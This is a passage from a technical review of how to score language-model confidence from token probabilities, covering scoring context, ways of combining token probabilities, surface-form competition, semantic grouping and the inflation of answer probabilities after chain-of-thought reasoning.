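The results were less consistent for base models. AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings, and the mean absolute change was 0.137. This would make sense if the bare question's scores are low partly because models learn to reply in full sentences during post-training. But base models often ignored the requested format, and the parser could read only 12% of outputs from Ministral-3-8B and 16% from Llama-3-8B. The answers it could read may not be typical, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

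Changing the context had little effect on four of the five original models when they answered multiple-choice questions from SciQ and MMLU with a letter. Their ECE changed by at most 0.057. The ECE of the fifth model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The average change in AUROC for all five models was 0.043.

The results are this stable partly because the multiple-choice "bare" prompt already told the model to reply with only a letter. Free-text answers scored after the request for a short guess are a better comparison. Scoring those answers after the generating prompt instead changed AUROC by 0.050 on average, close to the multiple-choice figure. The averages cover different sets of questions, but they suggest that the instruction to give only the answer matters more than the letters themselves.

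All the answers in the main experiments were short and in English, and no model reasoned before answering. Kim and Kang did not test any closed models. The size of the shift could therefore be quite different for a long answer or a current hosted model.

### Why an answer scores higher where the model chose it

Greedy decoding tends to select answers that score high in the context that generated them. Suppose one prompt gives " The" a probability of 0.60 as the first token and " Beatles" 0.35, while a second prompt gives them 0.40 and 0.55. The model will answer "The Beatles" after the first prompt and "Beatles" after the second. At the first token where the two answers differ, the prompt that produced each answer gives that answer's token a higher probability than the other's. Later tokens can reverse this advantage for a particular question, but it should remain on average.

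To measure this effect, Kim and Kang generated a second set of answers with the prompt that asked only for a short guess. The two prompts gave different strings on about 60% of the questions, sometimes perhaps only because the model worded the same answer differently. On those questions, they scored both answers in two contexts:

- After the full prompt that produced the original answer, the original scored 0.318 higher than the new one.
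- After the request for only a short guess, the original scored 0.121 lower.

The model had not generated either answer from the bare question. Scored after that question, the two sets of answers had nearly equal means across all the questions, 0.149 and 0.157.

Selection explains only part of the large shift between contexts. The full prompt had not produced the new answers, but their mean score also rose, from 0.157 after the bare question to 0.545 after that prompt. About 40% of them were identical to the original answers, so the rise would be smaller for entirely different answers. Even so, the instruction seems to raise scores well beyond the effect of selection.

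### The score and the label must describe the same answer

Forced scoring makes it easy to break Kim and Kang's alignment rule, which requires the token score, the stated confidence and the label to all describe the model's own answer. Because a benchmark supplies a reference answer, an evaluator can score that string without parsing the model's output. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.60 and gives the reference answer, "Canberra", 0.30. The evaluator should record a confidence of 0.60 and a wrong answer. Scoring the reference would pair the wrong answer with 0.30, making the model's confidence in its mistake look appropriately low.

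Kim and Kang made this substitution to measure its effect. When they scored answers after the generating prompt, the mean score fell from 0.732 to 0.273, and the ECE changed by 0.224 on average. When they scored answers after the bare question, the mean fell from 0.149 to 0.101, and the ECE changed by only 0.054.

Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783 after the generating prompt and from 0.568 to 0.617 after the bare question. After the generating prompt, the model's own answer averaged 0.833 when the model was right and 0.658 when it was wrong, while the reference averaged 0.460 and 0.105. The reference separates right from wrong more sharply because a wrong answer means the model preferred something else to the reference. But calculating this score requires the answer key, which is already enough to check whether the model is right, so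 the higher AUROC doesn't show how well the model could identify its own mistakes in use.

### Is the generating prompt the right default?

If a system scores its own answers to decide whether to show them, the natural choice is to score them after the prompt that generated them, because that is the context in which the system chose them. This prompt also ranked answers well. For Kim and Kang's second set of answers, AUROC was 0.775 after the generating prompt, 0.730 after the full confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question. The generating prompt clearly beat the bare question in both sets. But its scores for the original answers were too high in every setting, so it is a good default for ranking answers, but its scores need further correction before they can be used as calibrated probabilities.

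The generating prompt should be the one the deployed system will use. If that system won't ask for a probability along with the user's question, the evaluation shouldn't add such a request before computing the token score. Saving the exact input tokens with each answer is the simplest way to reproduce the context, including any text the chat template adds. If a hosted model returns log-probabilities only for text it generates, the answer can only be scored after the prompt that generated it.

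The case for scoring an answer after the prompt that generated it is weaker when the model checks an answer written by a person or another model. There may be no such prompt to reproduce, and the writer may have used words that the model would rarely choose. If the evaluator scores the answer after the model's own prompt, a threshold based on the model's answers could be far too strict. In Kim and Kang's results, the reference answers, which the benchmarks count as correct, averaged 0.273 in that context, while the model's own wrong answers averaged 0.658. A threshold of 0.6 would accept many of the model's mistakes and reject many of the reference answers.

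Scoring answers after the bare question avoids favouring the model's own answer, but the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. A more practical option is to score all the outside answers after one fixed prompt that asks for a short answer, and to set the threshold using labelled answers from the same source. Kim and Kang also recommend calibrating such a check on answers from that source. A system choosing between the model's answer and an outside one still can't compare their scores fairly, because the model's answer keeps its advantage under the prompt that produced it.

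## Turning token probabilities into one score

Forced scoring gives a probability for each token of an answer, but ECE and AUROC require one score for the whole answer. Papers often call the combined score "normalised", which can refer to length (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) or to candidates (one answer's probability divided by the total for all the listed answers). Nikas and colleagues use both in one paper, the first for open-ended questions and the second for multiple-choice ones. The term "normalised probability" alone is therefore not enough to define the score in a methods section.

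### Five scores and what they are probabilities of

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the answer's $t$-th token given the context and the earlier answer tokens, $L$ the number of tokens in the answer, and $C$ a list of candidate answers.

| Score | Formula | Event it is the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | $p(a) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t$ | The output begins with exactly these tokens |
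| Length-normalised likelihood | $\left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L}$ | None, unless the answer is a single token |
| First-token probability | $p_1$ | The output begins with the answer's first token |
| Minimum-token probability | $\min_t p_t$ | The model writes the answer's least likely token, having written the ones before it |
| Candidate-normalised probability | $p(a) / \sum_{c \in C} p(c)$ | The model gives this answer, assuming it gives one of those listed |

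These are probabilities of what the model would write if it sampled at temperature 1, not of the answer being right.

The joint probability covers every output that starts with the answer, including longer answers. For "New York" it includes "New York City", and for "12" it includes "12.5". To get the probability that the model writes "New York" and stops, the evaluator has to multiply the joint probability by the probability of the token that ends the answer, such as a line break or the end-of-reply marker. The last row of the table applies only if no candidate is the start of another.

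Papers also use other names and rules. Kim and Kang reviewed fifteen methods from twelve published comparisons of stated and probability-based confidence. Nine combine token probabilities, and seven of those have a clearly stated rule. The rules include the product of the token probabilities, their arithmetic mean, and inverse perplexity, which is another name for the length-normalised likelihood.

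### How length affects each score

The following answers show how far the scores can disagree.

| Token probabilities | Joint | Length-normalised | First token | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.50, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95, 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The joint probability is higher for the first answer (0.70) than for the second (0.56). The geometric mean reverses the order because the second answer's two high-probability tokens raise its average to 0.83.

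In the third row, the first token has a probability of 0.50, and the other three might only complete a name that the first one began. Those three are almost no evidence of whether the name is right, but they raise the score from 0.50 to 0.83. Nine such tokens would raise it to 0.92. The number of such tokens depends partly on the tokeniser, which tends to split rare names into more pieces than common ones. Length normalisation could therefore inflate confidence in rare names, which may be the ones the model has learned least about.

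The last row could be "New Orleans" from a model that is almost sure the answer starts with "New" but can't decide between New Orleans and New York. The first-token probability doesn't reflect this doubt. The minimum does, but it doesn't accumulate doubt over several tokens, so it is 0.90 whether the answer has one token at 0.90 or ten.

A longer answer should have a lower joint probability if the extra tokens add claims that could be wrong. For example, if an answer lists five items and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the whole list is right only 59% of the time. But if the extra tokens only settle the phrasing, they lower the joint probability without making the answer less likely to be correct.

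*MARS* (2024), which proposes scoring responses by meaning, credits the length-normalised score to Malinin and Gales's *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020). They studied translation and speech recognition, where outputs are sentences of very different lengths. A model's distribution over long sequences can be more spread out (have higher entropy), so they divided every uncertainty measure by the sequence length.

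In one test, Malinin and Gales ranked translations by uncertainty and replaced the most uncertain ones with reference translations, to see how quickly the average quality rose. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 100 is perfect, the length-normalised log-likelihood of the output scored 45.8 for English to German. Entropy averaged over positions, which also takes account of tokens the model didn't write, scored 28.1. This is a good reason to score the tokens the model actually wrote. Both measures divided by length, so the comparison doesn't show whether that helps, but Malinin and Gales also report that length normalisation was important in their experiments.

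Length normalisation suits speech recognition better than question answering. Transcript quality is usually measured as errors per word, so it is also normalised by length. A short answer is either right or wrong, and one bad token can make it wrong.

### Dividing by the listed answers

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.42, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.04 to the four option letters of a multiple-choice question, and the remaining 0.30 to other tokens. The raw confidence in the first option is 0.42. Dividing by the four options' total gives a candidate-normalised probability of 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60.

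The better figure depends on what the 0.30 represents. If it covers replies that begin with a space, a bracket or "The" before giving the same letter, it reflects only format, and 0.60 better describes the model's preference. If it covers replies such as "None of these is correct", dividing it out hides real doubt about the whole list. It could also cover replies that start to write out an option's text instead of giving its letter.

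The missing probability could change which option comes first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't happen if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here the outside probability is 0.30 and the gap is 0.24, so the condition fails. If more than 0.24 of that 0.30 belonged to other ways of giving the second option, that option could be ahead.

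The normalised score also doesn't show how much probability fell outside the options. Option probabilities of 0.0042, 0.0018, 0.0006 and 0.0004 give the same 0.60, although the model would answer with a letter less than 1% of the time. Reporting the total probability on the options, 0.70 in one case and 0.007 in the other, shows the difference and takes no extra computation.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* compared the ECE from raw and candidate-normalised first-token probabilities of an answer letter or label, across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two ECEs differed by 0.149 on average. Some very large differences raised this average, and the median was only 0.065. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on a set of film reviews, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. The average difference was also larger for prompts with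 worked examples (0.247) than for prompts that only put the instruction first (0.085). With worked examples, the model often spread its probability over letters from the examples.

The study recommends normalising when comparing results across papers or across tasks with different numbers of options. This removes differences in format but doesn't make the scores fully comparable, because the most probable of $k$ options always gets a score of at least $1/k$. The lowest possible confidence in the model's preferred answer is therefore 0.50 with two options and 0.10 with ten.

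An API that returns only the most likely tokens may omit some option letters. Even with 200 tokens returned per position, all the option letters appeared for only 78.6% of MMLU-Pro questions in the study, although the missing letters had very little probability. A missing letter can't be more probable than the least likely token returned, so the evaluator can calculate the largest effect the omission could have on the total.

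### Bias toward particular letters

A model may favour a letter for reasons unrelated to the option beside it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) lists three biases that contextual calibration, the correction using "N/A" as the input, is meant to remove. A model with these biases favours labels that are frequent among the examples in the prompt, labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and tokens that are common in general. All three biases could affect option letters.

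Candidate normalisation can't remove such a bias, because it multiplies every option's probability by the same factor. Suppose a model has no information about the answer to a question and, because of this bias alone, gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. These already sum to 1, so normalising changes nothing, and the model's confidence in A is 0.40 although A has only a 0.25 chance of being right.

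Rotating the options is a straightforward remedy. The evaluator asks the question four times, so that each option appears once beside each letter, and averages the probability of each option's text over the four versions. In the example, every option then averages 0.25. This requires four times as much scoring, and the option with the highest average may differ from the model's original answer. If it does, the evaluator has to decide which answer to grade and use the confidence for that answer.

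### When several wordings share the probability

With free-text answers, the probability can also be split among different ways of saying the same thing. Suppose a model's complete answer to a question is "New York City" 35% of the time, "NYC" 30% and "New York" 25%. Each answer looks doubtful on its own, but their combined probability is 90%.

This makes the joint probability look underconfident whenever the correctness rule accepts all three wordings, because the label depends on the meaning but the score covers only one wording. If the model is right on 90% of such questions, a confidence of 0.35 is 55 percentage points too low. The ranking also gets worse, because an answer with only one natural wording, such as "Canberra", can score higher than an equally likely answer whose probability is split across several.

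Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but the model would more naturally generate "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, so the wrong option "Puddle" can score higher. In another, GPT-3 had to explain why a bar closed. It assigned a log-probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" and −20 to "it was 3:30AM". With natural logarithms, that makes the second wording about 55 times less likely, although it is just as good an explanation.

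Their remedy is to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short, generic phrase:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{p(a \mid \text{question})}{p(a \mid \text{generic phrase})}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For the question about water, the generic phrase is "the answer is:". If "Whirlpool bath" had probability 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the phrase, its ratio would be 200. "Puddle", with probabilities of 0.010 and 0.0005, would have a ratio of only 20. "Whirlpool bath" would therefore score higher, even though "Puddle" is more likely after the question.

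Holtzman and colleagues tested this score on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It had the best or tied-for-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. The results below are for the largest GPT-3 model and include two of the three datasets where the score did not do consistently well.

| Dataset | Accuracy with joint probability | With length-normalised likelihood | With PMI |
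|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (science exams) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

No rule is best on every dataset. Length normalisation helps on two of the four and hurts on the other two. Holtzman and colleagues suggest two reasons why it might help. First, the softmax may leave slightly too much probability on irrelevant tokens at each step, so longer answers lose more probability. Second, tokenisers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in a phrase is a rough guide to how rare it is in general. Dividing by length might then correct for rarity much as PMI does, but less precisely.

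Their evidence that competition between wordings causes the problem is less clear than the gains in accuracy. They reversed each question in a dataset of causes and effects so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, which removes the competition. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of the joint probability, that accuracy should have risen. It rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest. The reversed questions were sometimes less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

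For calibration, PMI can't serve directly as confidence because a ratio of 200, for example, isn't a probability. It can still help choose or rank answers.

### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) deals with competing wordings by adding their probabilities together. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. A program puts two answers in one group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. The probability of a meaning $m$ is the sum over the different answers $s$ in its group:

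$$p(m) = \sum_{s \in m} p(s \mid \text{context})$$

The method then computes the entropy of these totals, $-\sum_m p(m) \log p(m)$, which is called semantic entropy. If the remaining 0.10 in the New York example belonged to "Los Angeles", the entropy would be 1.31 over the four wordings but 0.33 over the two meanings, because most of the uncertainty is about how to phrase the answer.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticises the earlier paper for introducing semantic entropy without a proper theoretical basis, and derives it from the standard theory of uncertainty in classification. For calibration, though, the group total is more useful than the entropy because it is a probability, 0.90 in the example, that the evaluator can compare with accuracy. Entropy describes the spread of all the answers to a question and can exceed 1.

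Adding the scores of answers that share a meaning gives the probability of that meaning only if the scores are joint probabilities. If each answer's end token counts as one of its tokens, "New York City" might have four tokens, "New York" three and "NYC" two. Their length-normalised likelihoods would be 0.77, 0.63 and 0.55, which add up to 1.95, and a probability can't exceed 1. According to *MARS*, *Semantic Uncertainty* uses length-normalised scores in place of probabilities when it computes entropy. These scores may still rank questions well.

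With long answers, two samples are rarely identical, and the samples together may cover only a tiny part of the total probability. It is easier to count how many samples fall in the same group as the greedy answer. If seven of ten do, the estimate is 0.70. This method, called sample agreement, estimates the group's total probability without using log-probabilities. It is imprecise with few samples, and the standard error of that 0.70 is about 0.14.

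The alternative wordings should be sampled from the model, which treats right and wrong answers alike, rather than taken from the benchmark's answer key. Some datasets list several accepted spellings of the right answer but none for wrong answers. Adding up the probabilities of the listed spellings would raise the scores of right answers only, so the confidence score would contain information from the labels.

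### How much the choice matters for short answers

Kim and Kang scored the same answers by length-normalised likelihood and by first-token probability. They report how switching between these scores affected the gap between stated and token confidence. Only the token score changed between the two comparisons.

| Scoring context | Average change in the ECE gap | Average change in the AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
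| Bare question | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Generating prompt | 0.060 | 0.026 |

These are averages of absolute changes, so they don't show which score was better. They are much smaller than the 0.287 change in the ECE gap from switching between the two contexts, but large enough to change the result of a close comparison. When Kim and Kang varied both the context and the way of combining token probabilities, the highest and lowest ECE gaps in each setting differed by 0.336 on average, compared with 0.292 when they varied only the context.

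The effect may be small partly because the answers were short. The two scores are identical for a one-token answer and should differ more for longer answers. Kim and Kang's comparison also leaves out the joint and minimum-token probabilities, so it doesn't show how much using those would change the result.

### Which score to use for each answer format

When the answer is an option letter, the candidate-normalised probability is the best default, provided the evaluator also reports the average total probability on the letters. If that total is often far below 1, changing the prompt so that the model reliably gives a letter is better than relying on rescaling. Rotating the options is worth the extra model runs when the evaluation measures confidence in individual answers.

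The score for a numeric answer should be the joint probability of its tokens, including the token that ends the number. A single wrong digit makes the answer wrong, and length normalisation partly hides doubt about that digit. If the three digits of "897" have probabilities 0.99, 0.50 and 0.99, their joint probability is 0.49 but their geometric mean is 0.79. When the correctness rule accepts equivalent forms such as "0.5" and "1/2", the score should be the sum of their probabilities.

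A short name is harder to score because it may have several wordings and its number of tokens is partly arbitrary. If there is enough compute to sample several outputs per question, the most defensible score is the total probability of the wordings that share the answer's meaning. With only one output per question, the length-normalised likelihood makes results comparable with much of the published work. Computing the joint probability from the same log-probabilities takes almost no extra effort, and a conclusion that holds under only one of these two scores probably reflects answer length.

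For a long phrase or a sentence, the joint probability is usually too small to read as confidence, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. Sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how often they agree is a better choice. If the evaluator can't sample, the geometric mean can still rank answers, but it needs recalibration on labelled answers of similar length before it can be treated as a probability.

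## Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

In the cases covered so far, the evaluator chose most of the text before the answer. A model that reasons first writes much of that text itself and has usually reached an answer by the end of it. The answer's tokens then get a high probability because the reasoning leads up to them, which can happen whether or not the reasoning is right.

### One trace out of many

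Let $x$ be the question, $r$ a reasoning trace and $a$ a final answer. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is a sum over every trace it could write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

A single output supplies only $P(a \mid x, r)$, for the one trace the model happened to write.

Suppose 60% of the traces for a question lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and after each trace the model gives that trace's answer a probability of 0.99. The evaluator then reads a confidence of 0.99 from any trace. But over all traces, A's probability is 0.6 × 0.99 plus at most 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, and B's is about 0.40. If A is right, 60% of sampled outputs are right, but the right and wrong ones all have a confidence of 0.99.

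Greedy decoding doesn't help, because it follows only one trace, which could end in B even though most traces end in A. The evaluator can't compute the sum exactly either and can only estimate it by sampling. A trace of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so even a very long list of traces would cover almost none of the total.

Useful reasoning should make the right answer more likely, so a high $P(a \mid x, r)$ is not a mistake in itself. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) reports that the right answer's probability is much higher after a written rationale than without one. The score becomes a problem when it rises about as much after bad reasoning as after good reasoning.

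### What reasoning does to the ranking of answers

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on models that take images as well as text. They gave four open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, four sets of questions about images: pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), general knowledge (OK-VQA), expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and maths (MathVista). Each model answered directly in one run and was prompted to think step by step first in another. They also compared one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a version trained to reason without such a prompt. The token scores covered only the final answer, so the reasoning could affect them only as context.

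Their main metric is the prediction rejection ratio. The evaluator rejects answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the error rate among those that remain. Random rejection would leave the expected error rate unchanged. The ratio compares how far the score improves on random rejection with how far a perfect ranking would:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the score's curve and the random one}}{\text{area between the perfect curve and the random one}}$$

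The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that is worse than random. Suppose one of four answers is wrong, so random rejection keeps the expected error rate at 0.25. A perfect ranking rejects the wrong answer first, so its error rate is 0 after one, two and three rejections. That is 0.25 below random each time, for a total improvement of 0.75. If the score instead rejects a right answer first and the wrong one second, the error rate is 0.33, then 0, then 0. The total improvement is then −0.08 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.42, and the ratio is 0.42 / 0.75 = 0.56.

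The table gives the ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B. Sample agreement is the share of ten sampled outputs that give the most common answer.

| Dataset | Joint probability: no reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained | Sample agreement: no reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
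| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 63.6% without reasoning to 70.4% with the reasoning prompt and 80.3% in the reasoning-trained model. Across these three settings, the joint probability of the answer became steadily less informative, until it ranked answers almost at random. Normalising the likelihood for length didn't help, since its ratio also fell, from 0.406 to 0.178 and then to −0.050.

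Prompted reasoning lowered the joint probability's ratio in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of them. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. The size of the effect varied a lot. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the reasoning-trained model had a ratio of 0.357, much closer to the figure without reasoning than to the one with prompted reasoning.

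### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the fall to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As the trace approaches a conclusion, the final answer becomes easy to predict from the text before it, so its token probabilities mostly measure whether the answer agrees with the trace.

If this is right, confidence should rise for wrong answers as well as right ones. On MathVista, Welch and colleagues cut Qwen3-VL-8B's traces off at successive points and measured the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. The probability rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

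An equal average rise doesn't necessarily worsen the ranking, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. The ranking gets worse only if the rise varies between answers for reasons that have little to do with correctness. One such reason could be how often the trace mentions the answer. Token confidence was higher for answers mentioned more often, even among wrong answers alone, while sample agreement and P(True) hardly varied with the number of mentions.

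The length of the trace doesn't explain the rise. Longer traces were associated with lower confidence after controlling for correctness, probably because models write more about harder questions.

The effect was most extreme in a small experiment by Welch and colleagues, who had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about and answer each of 200 MathVista questions several times, with its earlier replies still in the conversation. After the first round, the model was mainly repeating itself, and the log-probability of its answer rose almost to zero, which means a probability of almost 1.

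The most direct evidence comes from editing the traces. Welch and colleagues replaced every exact mention of the model's answer with a mask marker, then force-scored the same answer after the edited trace. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They used only questions where the trace mentioned the answer. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio of the joint probability.

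| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (the model's direct answers) | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the mentions recovered about 94% of the ranking quality lost to reasoning, while random masking recovered much less. The answers and their correctness labels stayed the same, so a change in accuracy could not have caused the gain.

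The MathVista results are much weaker evidence. Masking the mentions recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and random masking made the ranking worse than chance. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking can remove tokens the calculation needs. When the answer is a number, masking it may also delete the same number from an earlier step. This damage could hide part of the benefit of masking the mentions, but the mentions may also matter less in maths than in general-knowledge questions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

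Another limitation is that Welch and colleagues sampled outputs at each model's recommended settings, which for Qwen3-VL-8B included a presence penalty of 2.0. Like a repetition penalty, this could make the model less likely to repeat the trace's answer as its final answer. The penalty is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the ratio also fell for InternVL3-9B, which was sampled without one.

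### Does the effect appear in text-only models?

Questions about images add a source of error, because the model can misread the picture and then reason soundly from the mistake. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on MMLU, a set of text-only exam questions in 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen letter.

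All seven models were more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. This may be partly because right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise.

The best part of the study is a comparison limited to questions where the model chose the same option under both prompts. On these questions the answers and labels are identical, so any change in ECE comes from the confidence score. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

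| Model | ECE on all questions: direct | After reasoning | ECE where the option stayed the same: direct | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of five of the seven models. On questions where the model chose the same option with and without reasoning, ECE rose for all seven. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini improved overall, probably because reasoning raised their accuracy more than their confidence. A model can therefore become better calibrated with reasoning even though reasoning inflates the score on any given answer.

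Fu and colleagues also describe a trace that reasoned coherently to a wrong option. The model gave that option a probability of 94%, and gave over 99% to options that followed correct reasoning. One example proves little, but it suggests that small differences between final probabilities very close to 1 can still carry some information. Rounding the saved probabilities to two decimal places could destroy that information, so it is better to save the log-probabilities at full precision.

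The study confirms the inflation in text, but it measures calibration and doesn't report how well the scores rank answers. Its models date from 2024 or earlier and reasoned only because they were prompted to. The study is therefore weaker evidence about current reasoning-trained models than the vision-language results are about the kind of model they tested.

### Where in the trace the answer becomes fixed

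If the final probability reflects a decision the model has already made, we should be able to find where in the trace the model made it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut text-only reasoning traces after each sentence, closed the reasoning block, and added "Therefore, the final answer is". They then recorded the model's answer and the probability of its most likely first token.

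Confidence usually jumped instead of climbing steadily. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The sentence with the largest increase, called the commitment boundary, came on average after 13 to 23% of the trace in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the dataset, and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The final-answer score is therefore often taken some time after the answer is settled.

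To check that the later text matters less, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for hard competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this result, because the second test left the first part of the trace intact and the model could still get the answer from it. The later text did have some influence, since the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs when they changed half of its numbers.

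The study included only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. Because every included trace has a large rise, the results show where in a trace such rises happen, but not how common they are.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, included traces in which the answer never changed. When they made Qwen3-4B answer at points during its reasoning, its answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change. The questions included tasks where the model chose a software tool, and on those the answer hardly ever changed. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the model gave the same answer at every point, including before any reasoning. These questions resemble the ones in Fu and colleagues' comparison, where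 reasoning didn't change the model's chosen option but raised its probability.

A model can settle on an answer well before it writes the answer down. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and searched the reasoning traces for explicit statements such as "the answer is". The forced answers matched the final one 65 to 86% of the time before such a statement and 93 to 100% after it. Settling early could explain why masking explicit mentions doesn't fully restore the ranking.

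Stopping the trace earlier doesn't easily fix this, because a score read partway through can be high for an answer the model won't give. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b's most likely answer often differed from its final one, and these earlier answers had an average probability of 0.69.

The evaluator also has to track the probability of the model's own answer throughout the trace, for the same reason that the score and the label must match at the end. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect traces in which the model took a shortcut to its answer, such as a hidden hint, by checking whether its confidence was high early on. When they tracked the probability of the benchmark's answer on maths problems, the AUROC was 0.947 if the hint gave the right answer, but 0.100 if training had rewarded the model for certain wrong answers, because the model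 was no longer giving the benchmark's answer.

In traces without shortcuts, confidence rose gradually on average. It could still have jumped suddenly in individual traces, since jumps at different points average out to a gradual rise.

### Scoring the answer without the trace

One remedy is to score the answer without the reasoning trace in the context. The evaluator lets the model reason, extracts its answer, and then computes the likelihood the model assigns to that answer after a prompt that asks for a direct answer. This takes one short extra pass and only works with a model that can score text the evaluator supplies.

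The drawback is that this score leaves out what the model worked out in its reasoning. A model might get a long multiplication right every time with written steps, yet give the right product a probability of only 0.10 when it has to answer at once, so the direct score would be far too low. This remedy suits recall questions, where the model mostly either knows the answer or doesn't, better than problems it can solve only in steps. Welch and colleagues' high ratios without reasoning don't settle whether the score suits answers reached by reasoning, because they were measured on answers the model gave directly.

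Confidence before reasoning also measures something different from confidence after it. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give both. The target for the first is the model's success rate on the question, and the target for the second is whether its answer is right. An estimate made before reasoning can help decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but it can't distinguish a good reasoning trace from a bad one on the same question.

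### Agreement between several traces

Sample agreement estimates the sum over traces directly, because each sampled answer comes with its own trace. When the model assigns each answer a probability near 1 given its trace, averaging those probabilities would give almost the same estimate as counting answers, so log-probabilities add little.

In Welch and colleagues' tests, prompted reasoning improved how well sample agreement ranked answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset that excluded the pet breeds. It also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of sample agreement in all 16 combinations. Among joint probability, sample agreement and P(True), joint probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 combinations without reasoning, while sample agreement had the lowest in 13 with reasoning.

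On the pet breeds, reasoning made sample agreement worse at ranking answers in all four models, so it was less robust there than Welch and colleagues suggest. A model that mistakes one breed for another may do so in every trace, in which case the traces agree on the wrong answer and sampling can't reveal the error. Welch and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Agreement among sampled answers can also understate how likely the most common answer is to be right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) sampled answers with reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the others. In the example with A and B, A might be right on nearly every such question even though its share is only 0.60.

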